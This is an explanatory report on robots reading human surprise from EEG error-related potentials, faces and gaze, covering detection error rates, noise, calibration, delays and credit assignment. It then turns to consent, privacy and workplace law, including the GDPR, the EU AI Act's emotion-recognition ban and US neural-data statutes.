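### Asking a question or waiting for a second signal

A robot can check an alarm by asking the person, like the arm that stops and asks. If people answer accurately, this removes nearly all the false alarms, but it interrupts people often. If the factory robot acts every ten seconds, its 1,000 actions take a little under three hours. In that time it asks 107 questions, 99 of them needless. With a needless question about every 100 seconds, most people would probably switch it off.

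The robot could instead ask only when two signals agree. Suppose a face detector has the same error rates as the EEG decoder, which is generous, and its mistakes are independent of the decoder's. It confirms 6.4 of the eight correct alarms and 9.9 of the 99 false ones, so 39 per cent of the robot's questions are justified and it asks a needless one about every 17 minutes. However, it misses 3.6 surprises in ten instead of two. With a more realistic second signal, the gain is much smaller. The gaze detector that worked without knowing when a failure began had roughly 70 per cent hits and 40 per cent false alarms. Adding it would raise the share of justified questions from 7 per cent to only 12.

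Two detectors monitoring the same person may also be wrong at the same time. The gearbox worker may startle, frown and turn her head when a colleague drops a tray behind her, setting off both detectors although the robot arm did nothing odd. If the face detector fires on half of the EEG decoder's false alarms instead of a tenth, only 11 per cent of the confirmed alarms are correct. Both detectors can also miss the same error, because a tired worker may show neither reaction. Researchers could measure how often false alarms coincide by running both detectors on the same long recording of the arm working without errors.

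A source outside the person, such as the robot's own estimate of what the person expects (M_H), is less likely to share these mistakes. Suppose the robot uses the decoder only after the 100 actions that M_H predicts might surprise the person, and that these include eight of the ten real surprises. The decoder then gives 6.4 correct alarms and 9.2 false ones, so 41 per cent of its alarms are correct. This is as good as a second detector and needs no extra sensor. But the robot doesn't use the decoder after the two surprises that M_H failed to predict, and those would have been the most useful for correcting M_H.

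When a false alarm does little harm, the robot can respond to either signal alone. With two independent detectors, this would catch 96 per cent of surprises, but only 5 per cent of the alarms would be correct. In *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals*, a simulated wheelchair plans a way around an obstacle after a single detected ErrP, so a false alarm leads to a detour. One participant completed 71 per cent of the tasks this way, with ErrP detection that was 72.9 per cent accurate. The same person completed 43 per cent when steering by looking at flickering squares. Decoding was more accurate with that method (84.9 per cent), but it needed several correct commands in a row.

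### Where the noise comes from

*Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) reports that the largest peak of the averaged ErrP was about 8 microvolts during calibration and 11 in the live sessions. A blink can produce a voltage ten times as large at the front of the head. The eyeball is electrically positive at the front and negative at the back, so every eye movement shifts the voltages on the scalp. Muscles in the brow, jaw and neck also add electrical activity.

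These artefacts are a particular problem for detecting surprise, because a surprised person's eyes and brow move at about the same time as the brain responds. A decoder trained on such data may partly be detecting facial movements. It could still detect surprise, but a camera pointed at the same face would then add less independent evidence than it appears to.

In offline studies, researchers can clean the recording thoroughly. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* used independent component analysis to split the EEG into separate sources, then rejected by hand those that looked like eye or muscle activity. A live system cannot wait for manual cleaning. Lopes-Dias and colleagues recorded each person's eye movements before the experiment and used those recordings to subtract eye activity live, but they also told participants to keep their eyes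 on the target.

Pan, Zander and Klug (2024), in *Advancing passive BCIs*, used a simpler live filter. It measures how far the voltage swings at the noisiest tenth of the electrodes and discards the whole stretch of EEG if the swing is too large. In a simulated live test, this raised the number of errors their decoder detected from 47 to 58 out of 96. The filter suits people who sit fairly still. If someone flinches when the robot errs, the filter may discard the EEG needed to detect their reaction.

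Even ordinary frequency filters work differently live, when they have only past data. Lopes-Dias and colleagues found that their live filter moved a negative peak from its usual place before the main positive peak to after it. The brain's response was the same, but a decoder trained on conventionally filtered data would have learned to detect a different shape.

Walking and reaching tug on cables and shift the electrodes. Dry electrodes lose electrical contact more easily than gel ones. In the block-moving study by Vukelić and colleagues, decoding was somewhat better with gel, though different people wore each kind. Achanccaray and colleagues say that safe use around robots requires wireless EEG that stays firmly in place.

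Cameras often lose the signal altogether. A respirator covers the mouth, goggles hide the brow and reflect light, and a worker who turns to fetch a part takes her face and eyes out of view. The robot's software should treat these gaps as missing data. If it records them as "no reaction", it will wrongly count them as evidence that the worker expected what the robot did.

### Detecting ErrPs without knowing when to look

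The calculations so far assume the decoder makes one judgement per action. In continuous use, the decoder isn't told when something surprising might have happened, so it has to classify the EEG repeatedly, and each classification is another chance of a false alarm.

Lopes-Dias and colleagues tested continuous ErrP detection live with 15 people, who steered a robot arm to one of two targets by moving a hand that was hidden from view. On 30 per cent of trials, the arm stopped partway and rose five centimetres. The decoder analysed the latest 450 milliseconds of EEG about 55 times a second, and reported an ErrP when two windows in a row passed a threshold chosen for that person. If it reported an ErrP after an error, the person regained control of the arm.

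The decoder detected 70 per cent of the errors. It raised no false alarms in 86.8 per cent of the correct trials and at least one in the other 13.2 per cent. Correct trials lasted only about two seconds, so if false alarms come at a steady rate, there would be about four a minute, or 250 an hour. The arm did not respond to these false alarms, so nobody experienced working with a robot that did.

The hit rate may also be slightly inflated, because in the live sessions any detection between the error and the end of the trial counted as a hit, a window of about five seconds. At four false alarms a minute, roughly 30 per cent of trials would have at least one in that window by chance. However, every participant's detections clustered within a second of the error, so most of the hits were probably real.

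Pan and colleagues won a 2023 competition with a decoder for the orthosis task, using what appear to be the recordings from Kim and Kirchner's study. When they gave the decoder the times of the errors, its balanced accuracy was 89.9 per cent. On continuous recordings, it found only 60 per cent of errors, even though the team knew from the rules how many errors each run contained and the minimum gap between them.

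One participant returned after three months for a live test of 120 movements. Without recalibration, the decoder detected 12 of 20 errors and raised a false alarm on two movements. Each movement took roughly 3.5 seconds, so this was one false alarm every three and a half minutes, far fewer than in the robot-arm experiment, although two events are too few to establish a rate. The participant squeezed a ball on noticing an error in half of the runs and did nothing in the other half. The decoder detected six of ten errors in both cases, which eases the earlier concern that orthosis decoders depend on the hand's response. If these rates held at a base rate of 1 per cent, about 27 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

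The results were worse in *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured*, where 12 able-bodied people steered a cursor with their brain activity while another decoder looked for ErrPs. The hit rate fell from 57 per cent in calibration to 36 per cent live, which was no better than chance. The decoder had only 22 error trials per person to learn from, and each live condition had five to ten errors. The cursor also followed its intended path poorly (the correlation was about 0.14 under full brain control), so people may not have had firm expectations about its movement that an added error could violate.

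In *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction* (2022), a simulated robot named its intended action and then pointed, and the person judged whether the two matched. The paper reports good performance from combining windows that slide forwards and backwards through the EEG. The design is useful for studying mental models because the robot's announcement can create a firm expectation, which its gesture then confirms or contradicts.

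Pan and colleagues point out that studies of continuous detection each use their own criteria, so their results are not directly comparable. Research on detecting movements from EEG uses a better measure, false alarms per minute. *A novel paradigm for fast training data generation in asynchronous movement-based BCIs* cites one detector with 55.4 per cent hits and 11.4 false alarms a minute, and another with over 80 per cent hits and fewer than two false alarms a minute. For a robot in daily use, the false alarm rate over several hours of error-free work would be more informative than a balanced accuracy.

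### Calibrating for new people, days and tasks

People's ErrPs differ in size, timing and position on the scalp, so most decoders need examples from each new user. Lopes-Dias and colleagues used 240 of each person's 360 trials for calibration, including 72 errors. A factory robot that surprised its user once in every hundred actions would need 7,200 actions to produce 72 surprises, or 20 hours at ten seconds per action. In practice the robot has to make mistakes on purpose during calibration. This teaches the new user that it often fails, which changes the mental model the decoder is meant to help reveal.

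Calibrating with frequent errors can also produce the wrong threshold. Lopes-Dias and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the hit rate multiplied by the correct-rejection rate. This is sensible for comparing decoders, but it does not account for the base rate, and a robot that rarely surprises people would need a much stricter threshold.

Researchers can avoid calibrating a decoder for each person by training it on other people's EEG. *ERP-XTTN* (Wyman and Hirshfield, 2026) did this with only three electrodes and a filter that used no future data. Its decoder compares peaks in a new person's EEG with typical waveforms from the training group. Across nine datasets, two of them with ErrPs, its area under the ROC curve was on average 0.025 below that of the best competing method. This is promising for cheap headsets, but the decoder was always given the time of the event.

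Wyman and Hirshfield also found that the EEG from false alarms looked more like the EEG from correct detections than the EEG from correct rejections. This resemblance does not show that people were surprised by something the researchers had not labelled as an error, because a decoder that works by matching shapes will raise false alarms mainly on noise that happens to have the right shape. Asking people what they had noticed after a sample of alarms would help to determine whether they had been surprised.

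Other shortcuts also reduce accuracy. *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* trained a decoder on artificial EEG. The decoder worked on several real datasets, but it did worse than personal decoders and its performance varied greatly between individuals. Fava, Villani and Sabattini (2025), in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, report that a wide set of hand-chosen signal features works better than traditional methods across users and experimental set-ups. *Feel Your Reach*, a project on controlling artificial arms, tested a generic continuous decoder live on eight people with spinal cord injuries and eight without. The injured group's ErrPs were weaker and more varied, which matters because people with such injuries are among the most likely users.

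A compromise is to train the decoder on many people and then adjust it with a little data from the new user. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that even a small amount of the user's own data is clearly better than none. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Transfer Learning and User-Specific Updates for Rapid Training of BCI Decoders*, trained a small network on five people and updated it briefly for a sixth. Accuracy rose by 10.0, 18.8 and 22.1 percentage points on three tasks. These were general EEG tasks, so ErrP decoders may gain more or less. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Render EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces Calibration-Free*, still describe the need for calibration as a severe limit on practical use.

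A personal decoder also becomes less accurate over time. For the participant who returned to the orthosis after three months, the hit rate fell from 93.5 per cent in the original recordings, when the decoder was told when the errors occurred, to 60 per cent in the live test. Some of the fall comes from the decoder having to detect errors continuously. But the hit rate also varied between runs in the live session, from 40 to 80 per cent, which Pan and colleagues attribute to changes in the shape of the brain response.

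Transfer between tasks has been poor for EEG, as with the cursor decoder that missed most of NAO's wrong head turns. Detectors that read faces may transfer better. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025), the paper on the arm that stops and asks, the face detector was trained only on an assembly task, yet implicit reactions revealed a larger share of the errors in packing than in assembly. This suggests that people's faces react to different robot errors similarly enough for one detector to be useful. It does not show that the detector worked better on the unfamiliar task, because the errors in the two tasks differed and the system also used speech.

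### Three sources of delay

A robot responds late to a person's surprise for three reasons. The person takes time to react, the detector to collect enough data, and the robot to change what it is doing. Classifying the data adds little delay. Pan and colleagues' decoder used 800-millisecond windows of data and took about 20 milliseconds to classify each one. In the robot-arm experiment, another 210 milliseconds passed between the program's signal and the arm's movement.

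The table compares the signals using results from the earlier experiments.

| Signal | Reaction | Data window | Alarm after the event | Strength of one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ErrP | Peaks mostly at 0.2–0.6 s | 0.8 s | About 0.8 s | Multiplies the odds of an error by 2.4 (head turns) to 120 (orthosis) |
| Face | Starts at 0.5 s (dropped box) | 3.7 s | 3.25 s (dropped box), 6 s (pipes) | Five in eight alarms correct, with one error per trial |
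| Gaze | Clearest at 3–8 s (frozen arm) | 5 s | About 8 s | Multiplies the odds by less than 2 |
| Hesitation | A few tenths of a second to several seconds | Not established | Not measured | Not measured |

These delays are too long for emergency stops. An arm moving at half a metre a second travels about 50 centimetres before it can respond to an ErrP, and about 1.7 metres before it can respond to a facial reaction. In a study of simulated assembly emergencies reviewed by Achanccaray and colleagues, a window of 250 milliseconds worked best. That would save around half a second, but the person still has to see the danger and react first. An emergency stop also has to work almost every time, whereas the continuous decoders missed at least three errors in ten. Force sensors and light curtains (beams that stop a machine when someone breaks them) respond faster and don't depend on anyone paying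 attention.

A robot can undo an action if the action is slow or reversible. An arm that has gripped the wrong part can put it back a second later, but a drill can't undo the damage once it has touched the fuselage. Questions and explanations can usually wait a few seconds. Learning can wait the longest, since a robot can update its behaviour at the end of the day if it can work out which action each alarm was about.

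### Crediting the right action

Suppose the gearbox worker asks for a bearing and sees the arm grip a shaft.

| Time (seconds) | What the arm does | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to 0 | Reaches into the tray | |
| 0 to 0.5 | Grips the shaft (the mistake) | |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Lifts the shaft | EEG, at 0.8 |
| 1.5 to 3 | Turns towards the worker | |
| 3 to 4 | Holds out the shaft | Face, at 3.25 |

If the robot penalises whatever it is doing when the alarm arrives, it will learn not to lift things from the EEG decoder's alarms and not to hand them over from the face detector's. It won't learn to avoid gripping the wrong part, because both alarms arrive after the grip.

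When the delay is nearly constant, the robot can subtract it from the time of the alarm to estimate when the error happened. Pan and colleagues subtracted 800 milliseconds to estimate when the arm gripped the shaft. In their simulated live test, the estimates for correctly detected errors were off by about 100 milliseconds on average. But delays can vary a good deal, even with EEG. In the brain-controlled cursor study, detections came 1.22 seconds after the error on average, with a standard deviation of 0.65 seconds.

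When the delay varies, a learning method can divide the penalty among recent actions, giving each a share equal to the probability that it caused the alarm, given how long ago it happened. Suppose face alarms come between two and four seconds after their cause, with every delay in that range equally likely (an invented distribution). An alarm 3.25 seconds after the grip began then points to a cause between 0.75 seconds before the grip began and 1.25 seconds after. Reaching into the tray gets 37.5 per cent of the penalty, gripping the shaft 25 per cent, and lifting it 37.5 per cent. Turning and holding out the shaft get none.

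The mistake therefore gets the smallest of the three shares of the penalty, but repetition can correct this. Suppose the arm grips the wrong part one time in five and the detector catches every mistake. Gripping the wrong part receives 0.25 of a penalty each time. Reaching and lifting each receive 0.375, but only one time in five, so their average is 0.075. After enough trials, gripping the wrong part has the highest average penalty. This works because the arm also reaches and lifts when it has chosen correctly. If the learning method treats "lifting a wrong part" as a separate action, that action follows every mistake and its average penalty stays at 0.375. The arm might then learn to grip the shaft and leave it in the tray.

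Some systems revise their labels afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* describes earlier work that waited for a clear error signal and then relabelled the whole sequence of actions leading up to it. Experimenters can also slow the robot down, as Akinola and colleagues did, but few people would want to work with a robot that pauses after every move.

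No time window would help much with the coffee robot, because its customers took almost 19 seconds to react on average and sometimes far longer. A window long enough to include the cause would cover much of the order, and each action would get only a small share of the blame, so it would be quicker to ask the customer what went wrong.

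## Consent, privacy and the law

A customer can decide how much to tell a robot that asks her what went wrong, but she has much less choice when the robot reads her reactions. She can keep an opinion to herself and, with some effort, keep a straight face. She cannot produce an ErrP for the robot's wrong turn while holding back her response to a colleague's mistake, so the electrodes pick up both for as long as she wears them.

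The recording also contains information that has little to do with the robot. ErrPs seem to shrink when people are overloaded or bored, so a manager who saw a worker's responses weakening could guess at her workload or her interest in the job. The headset that Chakraborti and colleagues used in 2017 scored engagement, relaxation and interest as well as stress and excitement.

### Recording, inference and training

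A person who agrees to be recorded has not necessarily agreed to every use of the recording, and a single signature covering all uses would hide which ones she objects to. The gearbox worker might accept a camera over the bench because the footage would help explain an accident, but object to software that reads surprise from her face. Or she might welcome a decoder that stops the arm, but refuse to let her reactions train a robot that will eventually do her job.

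Consent to training is the hardest to reconcile with how researchers work, because people who know that their faces are being used to train a machine may change how they react. Researchers therefore have a reason to withhold the purpose at first, as in the bus experiment. If the training happens later, they can explain the purpose after the session and ask for consent again before they use the data. Asking afterwards would have been too late for the ten people whose bus learned as they watched.

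People can also reuse recordings in ways that nobody planned when they were made. Years after Ehrlich and Cheng recorded people's responses to NAO's head turns, another group used the recordings to train a simulated arm. That use was harmless, but someone else might download such recordings and decode something more sensitive from them.

### Withdrawing after the robot has learned

If the worker withdraws her consent after a month, her employer can stop recording her and delete the files, but her reactions have already changed the robot. Under the Q-learning rule from the reaching experiments, ignoring the term for future rewards, 20 further updates of the same action would reduce the effect of one of her reactions to about 12 per cent of its original size. The robot can't simply subtract the rest, because her reaction also influenced what it did next, and therefore what her colleagues reacted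 to.

The cleanest remedy is to retrain without her data. This is easy for a decoder trained on stored recordings from six people, since the other five sets of recordings are still available. It is much harder for a robot that learned live at the bench, because her colleagues would have to repeat their sessions with a robot she had never influenced. In the two-stage method of Akinola and colleagues, a researcher could delete one person's 1,000 decoded responses and the small network trained on them, but the second learner would keep whatever it had learned under that network's guidance.

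Designers can make it easier for people to withdraw consent by storing what they know about each person separately from the policy the robot uses with everyone. For example, Wang and colleagues keep a list of the actions each user expects, and deleting one user's list leaves the others intact. The drawback is that the robot can't use what it learns from one user to help the next.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, but an organisation generally has to erase data it has no other legal ground to keep. How this applies to a trained policy is less clear. A robot that has become slightly better at fetching bearings reveals almost nothing about the worker, but a decoder tuned to her brain, or an M_H that lists her false beliefs, is plainly about her. It would be reasonable to delete the recordings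 and the personal decoder and M_H, and to tell people before they start that general improvements to the robot will remain.

### A taped area in a university hallway

No researcher was there to ask customers for permission, so the designers of the coffee robot in *Signal or 'Noise'* had to build consent into the installation. They taped off an area around the robot and put up signs beside it and on the doors leading to the hallway. According to the signs, anyone who stepped over the tape was willing to be recorded. Customers gave explicit consent on the touch screen before ordering, and the researchers kept recordings only if the customers also filled out a written form.

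A separate depth camera detected when someone entered the area by comparing its current image with one taken during set-up. It treated any new object within a certain distance as a person. The system did not store this camera's video. When someone crossed the tape, the system started the cameras and the microphone that collected data.

The recording therefore began before the customer reached the consent screen. Stepping over the tape counted as permission to record, but whether the researchers could use the recording depended on the later steps. At least eight times, someone approached the robot but left without ordering, and the researchers excluded these visits from their data.

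The arrangement protected passers-by in several ways. Signs on the doors warned them before they reached the robot, they could stay outside the tape, and the only camera that ran all the time kept no video. But once a customer had started the recording, the microphone could pick up voices from outside the tape, and the cameras could film people walking past because they had a wide view to capture groups. In 15 per cent of interactions, customers talked to passers-by at times other than during the robot's errors. The researchers analysed only participants' data and excluded passers-by's audio, but only after the microphone had picked it up.

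Consent is harder to get from groups, because one person cannot consent for six friends by tapping a screen. If one of them refuses to sign the form, the researchers have to discard the recording or remove her from it, even though the others may have been reacting to her. A robot can track returning customers' mental models only if it recognises them, and someone who agrees to be filmed while buying a coffee may not want the robot to keep a record of how she reacted last week.

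Some customers read the consent forms while the robot was failing to make their coffee. The study counts this as a sign of disengagement. This behavior also suggests that at least some of them had agreed on the screen before reading the details.

### Helmets that workers have to wear

Chakraborti and colleagues proposed their system for settings such as factories, where the use of these wearables "can be enforced". They argued for it on safety grounds, citing at least four deaths caused by misunderstandings between robots and workers. They also mentioned a worker crushed by a robot arm at a Ford factory in Michigan in 1979 and a similar accident at a Volkswagen factory in Germany in 2015. They argued that speech and gestures are ambiguous and that a factory can impose a clearer form of communication. Workers there already have to wear helmets and goggles, so adding electrodes and a display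 would only modify existing equipment.

The argument is somewhat persuasive. If a helmet sensor reliably prevented deaths, an employer could justify requiring it for much the same reasons as the helmet, especially since one worker's refusal might endanger others.

Unlike an ordinary helmet, the headset transmits information about its wearer. In the proposed system, a shared server called the Consciousness Cloud would give robots real-time access to every worker's mental state, including stress levels. A dashboard displayed each of the headset's scores alongside the raw EEG, and Chakraborti and colleagues suggest it would be especially useful to the floor manager. A worker who found the robot's new routine stressful would reveal that to her manager even if she didn't want to.

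A worker could hardly refuse to wear a helmet that records her brain signals. She depends on her employer for her income, so she may sign a consent form because she fears what will happen if she doesn't. European data-protection authorities are sceptical of employees' consent for this reason. Even where the helmet is officially voluntary, a worker who is the only one not wearing it may have to explain why.

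Reading the worker's brain is also harder to justify on safety grounds than the system as a whole. Besides marking the robot's next object, the goggles showed how far its arm could reach, so people could avoid a collision. An ErrP comes too late to trigger an emergency stop. A factory could therefore use the display without the electrodes and probably keep most of the protection.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

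An employer in the European Union would now have to consider the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, one of the explanatory notes that accompany the Act, lists surprise among the emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

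Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban broadly. They count factories and warehouses as workplaces, and they name EEG and eye tracking as sources of biometric data. They also warn against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an attitude.

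Merely detecting an expression is not emotion recognition. The Commission's examples exclude software that counts a newsreader's smiles but include software that infers from a frown that an employee is unhappy. A face detector that reported only "brow lowered" would presumably be excluded too, but a robot that stops because it classifies a lowered brow as surprise has inferred an emotion.

An ErrP decoder is harder to classify. Its designer could argue that "error perceived" is a judgement about the robot, like pressing a button marked "wrong", and not an emotion. The experiments partly support this argument, since several decoders seem to have detected bad outcomes rather than surprise. However, the Commission wants "emotion" interpreted broadly, and a company that advertised its product as a surprise detector would struggle to make the argument.

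The safety exception covers only threats to life and health, not to property, and the Commission expects employers to ask whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. The exception does not allow general monitoring of stress. Measuring stress or lack of concentration may be acceptable where these pose a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines, but the employer may not then use the data for anything else, such as assessing performance. Employers must also consult workers or their representatives as employment law requires.

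The table applies this reading to a factory with robots.

| Use | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Showing a manager how stressed each worker is | Prohibited |
| Training a robot on workers' surprise so that it does its job better | Probably prohibited |
| Stopping a dangerous arm when a worker is alarmed | Possibly allowed, if light curtains and similar devices are not enough |
| Detecting that a worker is tired | Outside the ban |
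| Following a worker's gaze to see which part she is looking at | Probably outside, if the system infers no emotion |

The second row matters most for the research described here. The wording of the ban contains no exemption for inferences used for harmless purposes. A company might still argue that the ban exists to protect workers from their employers, and that a robot correcting its own behaviour does not judge anyone. The Commission does allow emotion recognition for training call-centre staff if the results cannot affect their assessment, but those trainees learn from their own data, whereas the gearbox worker would be supplying data to improve a machine.

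The fatigue row shows how uneven the protection is. Under this ban, an employer could use an EEG helmet to find out whether someone is tired, but not whether a robot surprised her. Data-protection law would still apply.

#### Disputed points

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis of the ban, points out that Article 5 mentions only emotions, although the definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions. The Commission treats the ban as covering both. If it does, the ban could apply to robots that predict from a worker's movements what she is about to reach for, which is far more ordinary than inferring her emotions.

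Another dispute concerns the definition of biometric data. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The AI Act's definition leaves out this condition, and the Commission relies on the omission. But under the Act's Recital 14, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR, which the Future of Privacy Forum says the Commission appears to have disregarded. If the GDPR's condition applies, a decoder that could not tell one wearer from another might escape the ban.

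The guidelines are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, so the courts will ultimately decide both questions.

Regulators had acted against emotion recognition at work before the ban. In a 2022 case that the Future of Privacy Forum describes, Hungary's data-protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings, and stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position. It treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, not biometric data.

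### Outside the workplace

A robot that reads its customers' emotions is generally legal in the EU, but the AI Act classes it as high-risk. Universities may be an exception, because the Act's ban on inferring emotions also covers educational institutions. If a university ran a coffee robot in its hallway that inferred students' surprise, the robot might be prohibited. A court could decide otherwise, because the ban seems aimed at systems that monitor or assess students.

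The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law. This exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory EEG study would therefore normally be exempt, while a three-week trial in a hallway might not be.

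Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says they must do this no later than when a person first encounters the system. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* reports that the draft guidelines applied the duty to later analysis of recordings as well as to live systems.

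A robot might mistakenly read the faces of people walking past, as the second coffee robot could. A notice on the ordering screen would come too late for them, so the notice would have to be visible before they came within range of the camera. Even then it would only inform them, and someone whose office is at the end of the hallway cannot easily take another route.

#### What the 2026 amendment postponed

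High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. It did not postpone the workplace ban.

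It also moved machinery, including industrial robots, to a part of Annex I where the Act's requirements no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. If a decoder served as a safety component of a robot arm, many of the technical rules for it would be in that law.

A system already in use before the new dates will generally have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A customer-facing robot that reads faces and is installed in 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years, although its operator would still have to tell people about it.

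### Laws on neural data

Several American states instead protect brain data as a category, regardless of what a company infers from it. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures in 2025.

These laws would protect the gearbox worker unevenly. Colorado's consumer privacy law doesn't cover people acting as employees, and it protects neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. California's law covers employees, but it mainly lets them limit how a company uses sensitive data and doesn't require the company to get consent first. Its definition of neural data also excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, so an ErrP would count but the same surprise inferred from a video of her face would not.

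U.S. Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed the MIND Act in September 2025. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use neural data and to recommend rules. It would not by itself give workers the right to refuse to wear a helmet that records brain signals.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. The recommendation is not legally binding, but it directly opposes the kind of dashboard Chakraborti and colleagues had in mind.

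In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, the company that made their headset, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator. Girardi had bought a different Emotiv model and sued over how the company stored and used his data. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymised the data. The court held that using such data for research requires specific consent, so accepting a product's general terms was not enough. The ruling supports asking people separately for permission to record them and permission to train on their reactions.

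### Keeping the data on the device

Engineers can reduce some of these risks by running the decoder on the helmet or the robot. The device could then discard the EEG and send out only one yes-or-no answer per action. The 2017 system instead sent raw EEG to a remote server. The coffee robot's depth camera comes closer to this design, since it only had to signal that someone was there.

But even yes-or-no answers can harm workers if they are stored under their names. Over the factory robot's 1,000 actions, the good decoder from the door example would record 107 alarms for a worker. A colleague whose decoder had half the false-alarm rate would have about 58. A manager could easily conclude that the first worker gets on much worse with the robot, although both were surprised equally often. The robot could avoid this by deleting each alarm once it had responded, or by combining the alarms of many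 workers before anyone saw them.

Discarding raw data also creates problems. Nobody can go back to check whether an alarm was false, or use old recordings to adjust the decoder when the wearer's brain responses change. Withdrawal becomes harder too, because a company that has deleted everyone's recordings cannot retrain a shared decoder without the data of the person who left.

Local processing does not get around the EU's ban either, because the ban applies to inferring an emotion whether or not anyone stores the result. A worker also cannot easily verify that the helmet deletes its data. A physical switch that disconnects the electrodes would give her more control if the robot kept working with them disconnected and nobody recorded how often she used the switch.
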